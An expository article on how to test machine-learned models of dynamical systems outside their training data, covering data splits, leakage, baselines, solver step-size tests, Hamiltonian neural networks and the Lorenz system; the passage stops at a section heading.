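# Learned dynamics or memorised data: testing models of dynamical systems beyond their training window

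## What a learned dynamical model is, and what lies beyond its training data

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a pendulum, a planet in orbit, the atmosphere or a population of hares. Scientists have traditionally found these rules through reasoning and experiment and written them as equations. A learned dynamical model instead uses a rule that a computer fits to recordings of the system. The rule can fit almost perfectly and still be wrong, because many rules can match the same recorded points and differ elsewhere. The usual check is to run the model beyond its training window, the stretch of time that its data cover. But there are several ways to go beyond the data, and a model can succeed in one and fail in another.

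### A pushed swing

A swing that someone pushes at regular intervals is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its textbook version is the forced damped pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod with friction and a rhythmic push. Hartl (2003), in *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations*, writes its motion as

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −cω − sin θ + ρ sin t.

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, ω the rate at which the angle changes, c the strength of the friction and ρ the strength of the push. In these units, gravity and the length of the rod both equal one. For a swing with ropes 2.5 metres long, one unit of time is about half a second, and the push repeats every 2π units, or 3.2 seconds.

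The state of a system is the set of numbers that, with the rule of motion, fixes what the system does next. The swing's state has three numbers: its angle, its velocity and the point the push has reached in its cycle. The velocity is needed because a swing at the bottom of its arc may be moving forwards or backwards, and the timing of the push is needed because it also affects what the swing does next. The space of all possible values of these numbers is the state space. The equations attach an arrow to every point of that space, giving the direction and speed of change there. These arrows make up the vector field, the F in dx/dt = F(x). Following the arrows from a starting state traces out a trajectory. Two trajectories never cross, because the crossing point would need two arrows.

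The flow map Φₜ takes any state to the state t units of time later. A camera that photographs the swing every Δt units records a state x, then Φ(x), then Φ(Φ(x)), where Φ is the flow map for one interval Δt. Sampled data are therefore direct evidence about Φ, but only indirect evidence about the vector field.

If the pushing stops, friction brings the swing to rest at the bottom. That resting state is an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into. An attractor can also be a closed loop, as when the swing repeats the same arc with every push, or a chaotic set, on which the motion stays within bounds but never repeats. One system can have several attractors. Wagemakers (2025, *The Basins Zoo*) finds that the pendulum has three with friction 0.2 and push 1.66, and the starting state alone determines which one the motion reaches. All the starting states that lead to an attractor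 form its basin of attraction. The border between these three basins is fractal, and every stretch of it touches all three, so a tiny change in the first push can change the outcome. With more friction, the pendulum has only one stable orbit.

Friction and push strength are control parameters, constants in the equations whose values shape the behaviour. A small change in one of them usually changes the motion only slightly, but at certain critical values it produces a different type of motion, which is called a bifurcation. *On Nonlinear Dynamics of the Pendulum with Periodically Varying Length* (2009) studies a pendulum that regularly lengthens and shortens, roughly as a swing does when a child stands and crouches on it. As the variation in length increases, the period of the motion can double repeatedly until the motion becomes chaotic.

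If two swings start a small distance ε₀ apart in state space, the distance changes on average as ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The two motions converge if λ is negative, and the system is chaotic if λ is positive and its motion stays bounded. For friction 0.1 and push 2.5, Hartl computed λ = 0.160. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is then 6.25 units, almost exactly one push, so the gap grows by a factor of about 2.7 with every push until it is as wide as the attractor. Someone who measures the starting angle to a thousandth of a radian loses the forecast after about seven pushes, and a measurement ten times finer extends it by only about two more. A pendulum without friction or push has exponents of zero, and nearby motions drift apart only in proportion to time. The Lyapunov time is about 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion and about five million years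 for the Solar System.

### Ways of learning a model

The most direct method is to fit a curve to each recorded quantity, with time as the input. The curve can be a polynomial, a sum of sine waves or a neural network. It contains no state, so it can't take a different starting angle as input. Beyond the training window, its predictions depend on its mathematical form, and a polynomial grows towards positive or negative infinity.

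A next-step network takes the present state as input and predicts the state one sampling interval later, so it approximates the flow map for that interval. To forecast further ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as the next input. This process is called a rollout.

In a neural ODE, the network represents the vector field. It outputs a rate of change, a numerical solver integrates it, and training adjusts the network until the integrated trajectories match the recorded ones. In principle, the user can then compute the state at any time. However, the solver makes errors when its steps are coarse, and training can adjust the network to cancel them, producing a vector field that works only with that solver and step size.

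Recurrent networks carry an internal state from step to step, which retains some information about earlier inputs. This helps when the recording holds only part of the true state, such as the angle of the swing without its speed, because under fairly general conditions a series of past values can substitute for the missing quantities. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network that takes little computation to train, because its recurrent connections are random and fixed, and only the output layer is trained, usually by linear regression. *Long-term prediction of chaotic systems with recurrent neural networks* (2020) reported that such models could at the time predict five or six Lyapunov times ahead.

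One can also look for an explicit equation. The best-known method, SINDy, searches a library of candidate terms, such as x, xy or sin x, for the few that reproduce the measured rates of change. The resulting equation holds even where there were no data, provided the library contains the true terms and the search finds them. If a true term is missing, the search selects other terms that closely match it within the range of the data but differ from it outside that range.

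A pretrained forecaster is trained on a large collection of other time series before it is used on the system in question. The user supplies a stretch of recent data, called the context, and the model continues it with no further fitting. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) found such forecasts competitive with those of models trained specifically for each chaotic system.

### Five directions of extrapolation

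Any of these models can be taken outside its data in at least five directions.

1. Later time. The test continues the same trajectory after the training window closes. In the *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, a benchmark with hidden test data, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) supply ten equal stretches of a simulation and score a forecast of the eleventh.

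2. New starting state. The equations stay the same and the motion begins elsewhere. *Integral Formulation of QENDy for Robust Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), for instance, trains on a run from the state (1, −1, 0) and tests on a run from (1, 2, 1). How far away the new start lies matters less than which basin it lies in. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for bringing dynamical systems theory into forecasting, report that the best current models usually cope with unseen starts inside a basin they were trained on. Another basin leads to an attractor that the training data may never have touched.

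3. New sampling step. Suppose the recordings of the swing are 0.1 units apart. Two applications of a next-step network give the state after 0.2 units, but nothing in the network corresponds to 0.05. A neural ODE can take the half step, and gets it right if its vector field is right.

4. New parameter value. Somebody oils the hinge, or pushes harder. A model with all its constants frozen cannot follow such a change, as *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) points out, so the tester has to supply either the new value or a little data from the changed system. The hard cases lie across a bifurcation. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) trains a reservoir computer on the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, at parameter values 23 and 24, with runs that all come to rest. At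 25 it then generates chaotic motion, like that of the true equations.

5. New question about the same system. The user may want the force on the swing, the position in which it could balance upside down, or the effect of grabbing a rope halfway through. Accurate positions do not guarantee any of these, because a network can compute positions from internal quantities that bear no simple relation to a force.

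No amount of data from one region of state space can guarantee that a model will predict well in another. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) explains that, without prior knowledge of the system, one can always imagine some convoluted behaviour that occurs only in the unobserved region. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) makes the same point about vector fields and concludes that to predict well far from its data, a model needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some rules over others. Its reservoir computers sometimes predict correctly in regions absent from their training data, and it suggests a preference for simple dynamics as one explanation. A test in an unvisited region is therefore partly a test of whether the model's inductive bias suits the system.

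### Why later time can be a weak test

For a system that has settled on its attractor, forecasting the future can be the easiest of the five tests. Such a system keeps returning to regions of state space it has already visited, so data from after the training window come from the same neighbourhoods as data from inside it. Wagemakers's method for finding attractors relies on this recurrence. His program lays a grid over the state space, follows a trajectory from cell to cell, and counts consecutive steps that land in cells already visited. When the count passes a threshold, the program classifies the trajectory as having reached an attractor.

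If a swing repeats the same arc with every push, a table holding one period of its motion will forecast it correctly forever, even though the table contains nothing about friction, gravity or the push. A chaotic system never returns to exactly the same state, but over a long recording it comes close to most of its earlier ones. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* lists this recurrence among the conditions necessary for statistical learning, since the training data must be representative of the states in the test. The recurrence also makes the test lenient, because a model may do well by memorising earlier states and what followed them.

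*Learning unseen coexisting attractors* (2022) trains a model on motion around a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface in state space. The model forecasts the next 150 units of time with a normalised error of 0.0033, and on a plot the forecast curve completely hides the true one. But the training data already covered this torus, so the error gives little information about the model's accuracy on the system's other attractors.

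Predicting later times is a harder test when the system has not yet settled, or when a control parameter drifts so that the future differs from the past. It is also hard in a chaotic system if the forecast has to stay on the true trajectory for many Lyapunov times, because a nearby state in the training data is then not close enough to forecast from.

### Three things called memorising

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes memorisation as storing specific training data by rote, and generalisation as extracting regularities that also apply to new data. This division is too coarse for models of motion, because researchers use "memorised" to mean at least three things, which different tests detect.

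A model may store the series as a function of time. A large enough network that takes time as its input can fit every sample exactly, including the noise. This is the easiest kind of memorisation to detect, because the forecast usually goes wrong soon after the training window ends.

A model may instead store stretches of its training data and replay them. It finds the stored stretch that most resembles the present and continues with whatever came next. Such a model passes any later-time test if the motion is periodic. If the motion is chaotic, its predictions stay accurate for a while, and for longer when the stored match is closer.

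Namikawa and Tani (2008), in *Learning to imitate stochastic time series in a compositional way by chaos*, similarly found recurrent networks storing their training sequences. The networks learned to imitate a random generator of symbols from four sequences of 500 steps each. The researchers measured how far the networks' output diverged from the sequences in the statistics of three-symbol strings. Increasing the number of internal neurons from 20 to 50 cut this divergence from 0.258 to 0.006 on the training sequences, but only from 0.309 to 0.291 on new sequences from the same generator, so nearly all the added accuracy was specific to the four training sequences. In a further experiment, networks with ample memory needed more data before they became chaotic. The researchers inferred that such a network can reproduce its whole training set exactly without extracting the chaotic rule behind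 it.

In the third case the model has learned a real rule, but one that is right only in the region the data covered. It can handle later times and new starting states within that region. Elsewhere its predictions depend on its inductive bias, which may or may not suit the system. Calling this memorisation is a stretch, since Hooke's law for springs is also right only for small extensions and is still a rule. In practice, though, the model can fail without warning outside its region, just as one that had memorised its data would. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* notes that the kinds can also occur together, with pockets of stored data inside a network that generalises broadly.

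### Splitting the data

How a researcher splits the data determines which of these failures can show up. In a split by time, the model is trained on the first part of a recording and tested on the last, so the test covers only later times. In a split by trajectory, each whole run is used for either training or testing, so the test includes new starting states. In a split by region, the researcher removes all samples from some part of the state space, such as those where the swing goes over the top, and tests the model there.

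Shuffling time-series data before splitting it into training and test sets, as is standard for photographs or survey answers, seriously weakens the test. Most forecasting models take in short windows of consecutive samples. If each window has L samples and the next starts s samples later, the two share a fraction (L − s)/L of their content. With L = 700 and s = 1, that is 99.86%. A random split therefore puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set.

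Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured the effect on networks that recognise places in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. These are classifiers rather than models of dynamics, but their windows overlap in the same way. Across 112 matched configurations, median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training and 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was also new. Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because a new phone or a new person also makes the task harder. The rankings are more worrying for anyone choosing between models, because among the 96 configurations that had learned anything useful, the ranking on the random split had practically no correlation with the ranking on new phones or new people.

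Leakage can have a smaller effect in forecasting itself. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a recurrent network on 1,462 days of temperature records, cutting the windows either before or after the split. Cutting them first made the error look up to 20.5% lower in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. With a single test block at the end of the series, the effect typically stayed below 5%, presumably because windows could straddle only one border. Splitting the data before cutting the windows avoids the problem. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this by dividing the raw recording into contiguous chunks, so that no window can cross from training into test data.

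Test data can also leak gradually through repeated retraining, however the data are split. Wyder and colleagues point out that because networks start from random weights, runs with similar training errors can have quite different test errors. A researcher who can see the test data can therefore keep retraining until a run scores well, so they argue that an independent referee should hold the test set. Even a leak-free split does not make a test hard, because once a system has settled, even a chunk far away in time lies close to states already seen in training.

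### Simple baselines

Before crediting a model with having learned anything, one should compare it with a few forecasts that involve no learning of the dynamics. The simplest repeats the last value. Its error one step ahead is roughly the speed of the motion times the sampling interval, so halving the interval roughly halves the error, and a tiny one-step error on finely sampled data may not show that a model has learned anything. Another baseline always predicts the mean. The third searches the past for the closest match to the latest stretch and copies what followed. Some pretrained forecasters have surprising difficulty beating it. On a settled system, it is the most informative of the three because it does only the second kind of memorising. If a network cannot beat it, the test gives no reason to think the network has found a rule.

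### One-step error, rollout error and valid prediction time

One-step error is the error of a prediction made one sampling interval ahead from a true state. The tester returns the model to the real trajectory after each prediction, so errors cannot accumulate. Namikawa and Tani call this open-loop running, and they call the rollout closed-loop. The difference is easy to miss in published results. *Adding Filters to Improve Reservoir Computer Performance* (2020) predicts the Lorenz system 13 samples ahead, about a quarter of a Lyapunov time, but the real signal drives the network throughout, as the paper states explicitly.

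Each step of a rollout adds a new error, and the chaos magnifies the earlier ones. If every step contributes an error of size δ, the total after a time t is roughly δe^(λt)/(λΔt), until it saturates at the width of the attractor. A model with a tenth of the one-step error therefore stays accurate for about 2.3 (ln 10) Lyapunov times longer, whether the error falls from 10% to 1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%. This estimate assumes that the rollout stays where the model is accurate, but a rollout can also drift into states that no data covered and never return. One-step error can't be used to detect this, because every one-step prediction starts from a true state.

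Valid prediction time measures how long a rollout stays within a stated error of the true trajectory, usually in Lyapunov times so that fast and slow systems can be compared. There is no agreed error threshold. *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) ends the measurement when the error reaches 0.9 of the typical size of the signal, and reports medians on the Lorenz system of 0.98, 2.06 and 4.13 Lyapunov times for three kinds of reservoir computer. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5 and shows a forecast of a chaotic wave equation that lasts about ten Lyapunov times. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) uses a threshold of one standard deviation in any single coordinate.

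*Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks* (2020) argues that the choice of error threshold hardly matters, because errors grow exponentially and soon cross any threshold. That is true for long forecasts. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.6 Lyapunov times, which is small for a forecast that lasts ten Lyapunov times but more than half the length of one that lasts 0.98.

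After the valid prediction time, the ordinary error becomes misleading. The average squared distance between two unrelated trajectories on the same attractor is twice the variance, while a forecast that always gives the mean has an average squared error of only one variance. Far enough ahead, the mean forecast scores better than the true equations started from a slightly wrong state. For late times, Durstewitz and colleagues therefore compare long-run statistics, such as how often the motion visits each region, and Wyder and colleagues compare frequency content.

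The same model can get very different results on the two kinds of score. On Wyder and colleagues' scale, a perfect match scores 100 and a forecast of all zeros scores 0. On one of their two test systems, a reservoir computer scored 99.9 for its short-term forecast but 57 for its long-run frequencies. When the training data contained noise, the long-run score averaged −33 and varied very widely between runs.

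## The pendulum: fitting the samples without learning the motion

Suppose someone films a swing that nobody is pushing, with hardly any friction, for ten seconds and records its angle every tenth of a second. A network that takes the time as input and outputs the angle can fit all hundred readings almost perfectly, but its predictions for much later times will bear little resemblance to the swing's motion.

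The network's output beyond the training window depends largely on its activation function, the curve each neuron applies to its input. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved this for the two standard choices in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. With ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs and a rising straight line for positive ones, the output approaches a straight line at late times. With tanh, which levels off on both sides, it approaches a constant. Adding layers or neurons does not help. The predicted pendulum ends up either turning over the top at a steady rate or hanging motionless at some angle.

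The theorems describe the distant future, and a network can still predict well shortly after its training window ends. *B-LSTM-MIONet* (2023) trained a network on the first 10 seconds of a driven pendulum's motion, and the error stayed within 0.58% up to 12 seconds. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a remedy, an activation function called Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a, which has a periodic part. Their Snake network continued a sine wave well beyond its data. But *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) used the same set-up and found that training often drives the frequency a as high as it will go, missing the correct value.

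Even a network that finds the right frequency has learned only one curve. A model of the vector field takes the state as input instead of the time, so it can handle a different first push. It also has an easier task at later times, because the swing keeps returning to the same angles and velocities. (A single orbit still leaves the law of a frictionless system undetermined, as a later section explains.)

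### Changing the step size

A model of the vector field can also fit every sample and still get the motion wrong, because training can adjust it to cancel its solver's errors. The simplest solver, Euler's method, follows the arrow F(x(t)) at the current state for a whole step h, so x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + hF(x(t)). The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, evaluates four arrows per step and averages them. With known equations, halving the step roughly halves Euler's error and divides RK4's by about sixteen.

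Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, turned this behaviour into a test for learned models. They train a network on data spaced Δt apart, then use it to compute a test trajectory at many step sizes h, some larger than Δt and some smaller. For Δt = 0.1, they suggest steps from 0.001 to 10. Error(h) is the average distance between the predicted and true states at the times the two have in common. The network passes if

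lim Error(h) ≲ Error(Δt) as h → 0,

which means that the error levels off at about the value it had at the training step, or lower. It does not fall to zero, because the learned arrows are never exactly right. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but Krishnapriyan and colleagues report that the errors of failing networks at small steps are orders of magnitude larger than those of passing ones.

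The first example was the harmonic oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, which describes a weight on a spring or a swing moving through a small arc. A network trained with Euler's method had a very low error at h = 0.1 and a much higher error at smaller and larger values of h. When a network was trained with RK4, its error fell as h shrank and then levelled off. The results were the same for the full pendulum, a predator–prey model, a pendulum in Cartesian coordinates (which solvers can handle only with very small steps) and a simulated fluid with two counter-rotating regions. For each system, the two networks differed only in the solver used to train them.

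The Euler network still failed when the sampling was irregular. In one experiment, the pendulum recordings were spaced about 0.05 apart, with timing jitter and missing frames, and both networks received the actual intervals. The Euler network's error was lowest near the average spacing.

### The false friction, worked by hand

The network for the oscillator was linear, so one can calculate what it ought to learn. Over a time t, the true motion rotates the state (x, y) by the matrix R(t), whose rows are (cos t, sin t) and (−sin t, cos t). A linear model with matrix W, run with Euler's method at step 0.1, multiplies the state by I + 0.1W. It therefore fits noiseless data at spacing 0.1 exactly if

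W = (R(0.1) − I)/0.1,

whose rows are about (−0.050, 0.998) and (−0.998, −0.050). The true matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The off-diagonal entries are nearly right, but the two entries of −0.05 pull the state towards rest, as friction would.

The false friction compensates for the error in Euler's method. The true motion is a circle in state space, and the arrow at each point is tangent to it, so a straight step along the arrow ends slightly outside the circle. With the true equations and h = 0.1, this increases the amplitude by 37% every period. Training produces just enough friction to cancel the growth at h = 0.1. At other step sizes, the amplitude changes at a rate of roughly (h − 0.1)/2 per unit of time, which gives the following results over one period of 2π.

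| Step h | Amplitude change, fitted matrix | Amplitude change, true equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +36% | +85% |
| 0.1 | 0 | +37% |
| 0.05 | −15% | +17% |
| 0.01 | −25% | +3% |
| towards 0 | −27% | 0 |

The true equations give inaccurate results at step 0.1 but converge to the exact motion as the step shrinks. The fitted matrix reproduces the rotation exactly at step 0.1, for all time and from every starting state, so a tester who kept to the original spacing could run it for a thousand periods and find nothing wrong. With much finer steps, the oscillation retains only about 4% of its initial amplitude after ten periods, and someone who interpreted the matrix as the oscillator's physics would wrongly conclude that it has friction.

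*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) divides the error of such a model into the difference between the true motion and the learned continuous motion, and the error of the solver. In the Euler model both are large, and they cancel at one step size. A more accurate solver has a smaller error, so a smaller error in the learned motion is enough to cancel it. Fitting the oscillator with RK4 at the same spacing gives a false growth in amplitude of less than one part in a million per period. Krishnapriyan and colleagues prove more generally that, for a linear equation in one variable, the error of the learned constant is at most cΔt^p plus a term for noise and imperfect training, where c is a constant and p is the order of the solver (one for Euler, four for RK4).

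The same problem can occur without a neural network. SINDy, the method that searches for an explicit equation, needs rates of change, which users commonly estimate from differences between samples. The simplest estimate is (x(t + Δt) − x(t))/Δt, which is Euler's formula rearranged. For the oscillator, it leads to the same matrix W, including the false friction. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that SINDy failed their test on both the oscillator and the pendulum with this estimate, but passed with a five-point estimate.

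### What a pass means

The researchers also tested both pendulum networks from new starting states. They trained the networks on trajectories sampled every 0.1 units and then ran them at h = 0.001. The RK4 network followed the true orbits closely, but the Euler network soon left them. The researchers take this as evidence that a model needs continuous dynamics to extrapolate to new starting states. However, the experiment changed the starting state and the step size together, and the worked example shows that an Euler model can be right from every starting state at its own step size. The Euler network's failure may therefore have come entirely from the step size. The RK4 result is more informative because that network handled both changes at once.

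A model that passes the test has learned some continuous motion, but not necessarily the true one. A network that learned a spring with the wrong stiffness could pass, since its error would be about equally large at every small step. The size of Error(Δt) therefore matters as well as the shape of the curve. Krishnapriyan and colleagues make the same point, and they restrict the test to systems that are not chaotic, divergent or extremely stiff.

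*Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) argues that a neural model cannot meaningfully resolve motion faster than the spacing of its training data. This is consistent with a pendulum network that works at a hundredth of its training step, because a pendulum sampled about sixty times per period has no faster motion between samples. An oscillator that made one extra full turn between every two samples would produce exactly the same data, and a network trained on them would presumably still learn the slower motion. The finer predictions rely on the assumption that the motion is smooth, which is true of a swinging pendulum.

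### A sine wave shifted by one

A well-known experiment seems to show a much cruder failure. In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) generated 2,000 sine waves with different frequencies and phases, each 60 points long. They trained four kinds of network to predict the last 30 points from the first 30, and tested them on held-out waves. They then added 1 to every value in the test waves and tested the networks again.

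| Network | Error, original waves | Error, shifted waves |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.012 | 1.242 |
| Fully connected, fed its own outputs | 0.009 | 1.554 |
| Transformer | 0.016 | 1.088 |
| Neural ODE | 0.012 | 1.214 |

The root-mean-square errors rise roughly seventyfold or more. Wang and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise when the data move to a different range. It looks like one on a plot, because the shifted wave keeps exactly the same shape.

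Shifting a sine wave up or down changes the equation it satisfies. A sine wave of frequency ω satisfies x″ = −ω²x, where x″ is the acceleration, so the force always points towards zero. Shifted up by one, the wave satisfies x″ = −ω²(x − 1), and the force points towards one. If x is a position, the shift corresponds to moving the spring's anchor. Of the five directions of extrapolation, this is a new parameter value, and the training data contained only one value of that parameter.

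Even a model that had learned the original law perfectly would mispredict the shifted wave. If it continued from the position and velocity at the end of the shifted input, with the right frequency, its prediction would differ from the shifted wave by 1 − cos ωt, whatever the amplitude. Over whole periods, the root-mean-square of this difference is √1.5, or about 1.22, close to the errors of the neural ODE and the sequence-to-sequence network. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a network that learned the law from one that learned nothing useful outside its range.

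A human would probably continue the shifted wave correctly by assuming that the zero of the scale is arbitrary. That assumption corresponds to a different law, x‴ = −ω²x′, which allows any centre. Both laws fit the training waves equally well. A fairer experiment would train on waves with several centres and test on a wave with a new centre.

The same researchers ran cleaner tests of new starting states on models of competing species, a nerve cell and an epidemic. They kept the equations the same and moved the initial values outside the training range. The errors of the four networks rose by a factor of about two to four, far less than the hundredfold jump. A method that was given the right equations and fitted only their constants did about equally well inside and outside the range. It also had the advantage of fitting each test series separately.

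### Building in a conserved energy

The false friction of the Euler model suggests another remedy, which is to use a network that can't represent friction at all. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, took this approach. The Hamiltonian of a mechanical system is a function H(q, p) of its position q and momentum p, and for a pendulum it is the total energy, p²/2 + 1 − cos q in simple units. The motion follows from its slopes:

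dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

An ordinary network outputs the two rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs a single number Ĥ, its estimate of H up to a constant, and a program differentiates Ĥ to obtain the rates. Training adjusts the network until these rates match the ones in the data. Along the resulting motion, dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0, so Ĥ stays constant and the state follows one of its contour lines. A Hamiltonian network cannot produce the matrix W from the oscillator example, because W's diagonal entries add up to −0.1 and the corresponding sum is zero for any Hamiltonian system.

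Energy drift is the natural diagnostic for such models. The tester runs a long rollout, computes the energy of each predicted state from the known formula, and records how far it moves from its starting value. This doesn't require the true trajectory. It is also unaffected by timing errors, which dominate the ordinary error late in a rollout, when a predicted swing may have the right arc but run slightly ahead or behind. For the same reason, good energy conservation doesn't prove that the motion is right. A predicted pendulum that stands still, or follows the correct orbit at twice the proper speed, has no energy drift.

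Greydanus and colleagues compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on three sets of single-pendulum data. The test loss below is the error in the predicted rates of change. For the image data, it also includes the error in reconstructing the images. The energy error is the mean squared difference between true and predicted energy over a rollout. All values are in thousandths.

| Data | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
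|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Measured on a real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Simulated, from images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

On the simulated states, the gain was modest. On the real pendulum, the ordinary network had almost a third of the Hamiltonian network's test loss and about 28 times its energy error. Anyone choosing by test loss would have picked the network that drifted away in a long run. The real pendulum had a little friction, which the Hamiltonian network cannot represent, and this probably explains part of that network's higher loss. The comparison also used a single trajectory, with the first four fifths for training and the last fifth for testing, so it included no new starting states.

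### Recent pendulum tests

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) and *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) both found that Hamiltonian networks had smaller energy errors on simulated pendulums, without a matching difference in the losses.

The most careful comparison is *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026). They gave both networks the same 70 training trajectories, nearly the same number of parameters and the same RK4 solver, and repeated the training five times. They estimated rates of change from the samples on both sides of each point, which produces no false friction for the oscillator. Each training trajectory lasted 10 units of time, and the test rollouts lasted up to 100, or about 16 swings.

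At 10 units the two networks' mean squared errors were nearly equal, at 2.8 and 2.3 millionths. At 100 units the ordinary network's error was 15.8 times the Hamiltonian network's. Its energy drift grew throughout and reached 0.0091, while the Hamiltonian network's drift stopped growing by 5 units and stayed at 0.0002. A test as long as the training trajectories would have missed nearly all of this difference. Still, 0.0091 is small for swings whose energies ranged from 0.04 to 0.85, and the ordinary network was still a decent model of a pendulum. When Kemunto and colleagues cut the data to eight trajectories, its error in the rates was half the Hamiltonian network's.

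A ratio can make a small energy drift look large. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates each change of state by gradually removing noise, on simulated pendulums. Its mean squared rollout error was only 0.00034, yet the energy in its rollouts fluctuated 36,000 times more than in the true trajectories. The true energy is constant, so the denominator of that ratio is little more than rounding error in the simulation. The model's energy fluctuated by 0.023, on a scale where the starting energies could differ by about 14. A more serious concern is that each rollout covered one second, about half a swing, which is too short to show whether the energy would drift away. The experiment also used a single training run.

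### Where the gain comes from

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that energy conservation does not explain why Hamiltonian networks do better than ordinary neural ODEs. They tested both on simulated pendulums with rigid or springy links, using rollouts 20 times as long as the training trajectories. The Hamiltonian networks had smaller errors. But when the researchers plotted energy error against rollout error, both kinds of model lay along the same line, so a Hamiltonian network conserved energy no better than a neural ODE with equally accurate rollouts.

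The reason is that a Hamiltonian network conserves its learned energy Ĥ rather than the true energy H. Training matches only their slopes, and small errors in slope can add up to a large difference in value. Gruver and colleagues also show that any model whose predicted rates of change are wrong by less than δ has an energy error below δT times the steepest slope of H, where T is the length of the rollout. The energy error of an ordinary network therefore grows at most in proportion to time, provided the motion stays in a bounded region.

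The researchers next added a penalty that pushed a neural ODE towards Hamiltonian form, but its long rollouts hardly improved. Second-order structure did help. They built the equation dq/dt = v, which defines velocity as the rate of change of position, into the model and let the network learn only the acceleration. This change closed most of the gap. It would also have removed part of the false friction in the oscillator example, where one of the two entries of −0.05 is in the equation for position. The remaining gap appeared mainly in systems described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations, and so presumably easier to learn.

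Gruver and colleagues saw the energy error of Hamiltonian networks grow steadily, which seems to contradict the flat energy drift that Kemunto and colleagues measured. The difference may come from the number of dimensions. The state of a single pendulum has two dimensions, and the contour lines of Ĥ are closed loops. A rollout keeps going round the same loop, so its true energy can't drift further than it did on the first lap. With several links, the states of equal Ĥ form a larger surface, and a rollout can keep moving into parts of it where Ĥ and H differ more.

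Second-order structure also cannot explain the result of Kemunto and colleagues, because their Hamiltonian network did not have it built in. The Hamiltonian form therefore seems to help in its own right on a single frictionless pendulum. However, they did not test an ordinary network with dq/dt = v fixed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage that simpler change would have provided.

The choice matters more when there is friction. When Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulums, the plain Hamiltonian networks fitted the data poorly. Neural ODEs with second-order structure did about as well as a Hamiltonian model with an extra term for outside forces. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, so the useful check is whether the model's energy falls at the measured rate.

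## The Lorenz system: small forecast error and wrong long-run behaviour

With a pendulum, a tester can run a model for many swings and compare each predicted position with the true one. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon loses the true trajectory, so the tester has to compare something else. The standard test case is a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

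dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = 28x − xz − y,  dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, and y and z describe differences in its temperature. With the standard constants 10, 28 and 8/3, the motion is chaotic. The attractor looks like a pair of thin wings, one around each of the points (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). The state spirals outwards around one point, then crosses to the other, and the number of loops between crossings follows no regular pattern.

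### How long a forecast can last

The largest Lyapunov exponent of the system is about 0.9, which makes the Lyapunov time about 1.1 units. Suppose someone has the exact equations but starts them from a state that is wrong by 0.001. The error grows as 0.001e^(0.9t) and reaches 10 at

t = ln(10/0.001)/0.9 = 9.2/0.9 ≈ 10.2.

Since x only varies between about −20 and 20, a forecast with an error of 10 is useless.

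Ten or twenty time units into a rollout, a nearly perfect model and a badly wrong one can both be off by the width of the attractor, so pointwise error at late times doesn't distinguish them. Noise shortens the time over which prediction is possible. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz equations three times from the same state with random disturbances. With 1% noise the three runs soon diverged, and with 10% noise prediction beyond one Lyapunov time was hopeless. They point out that published forecasts lasting many Lyapunov times all come from simulations without noise.

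### Measures of long-run behaviour

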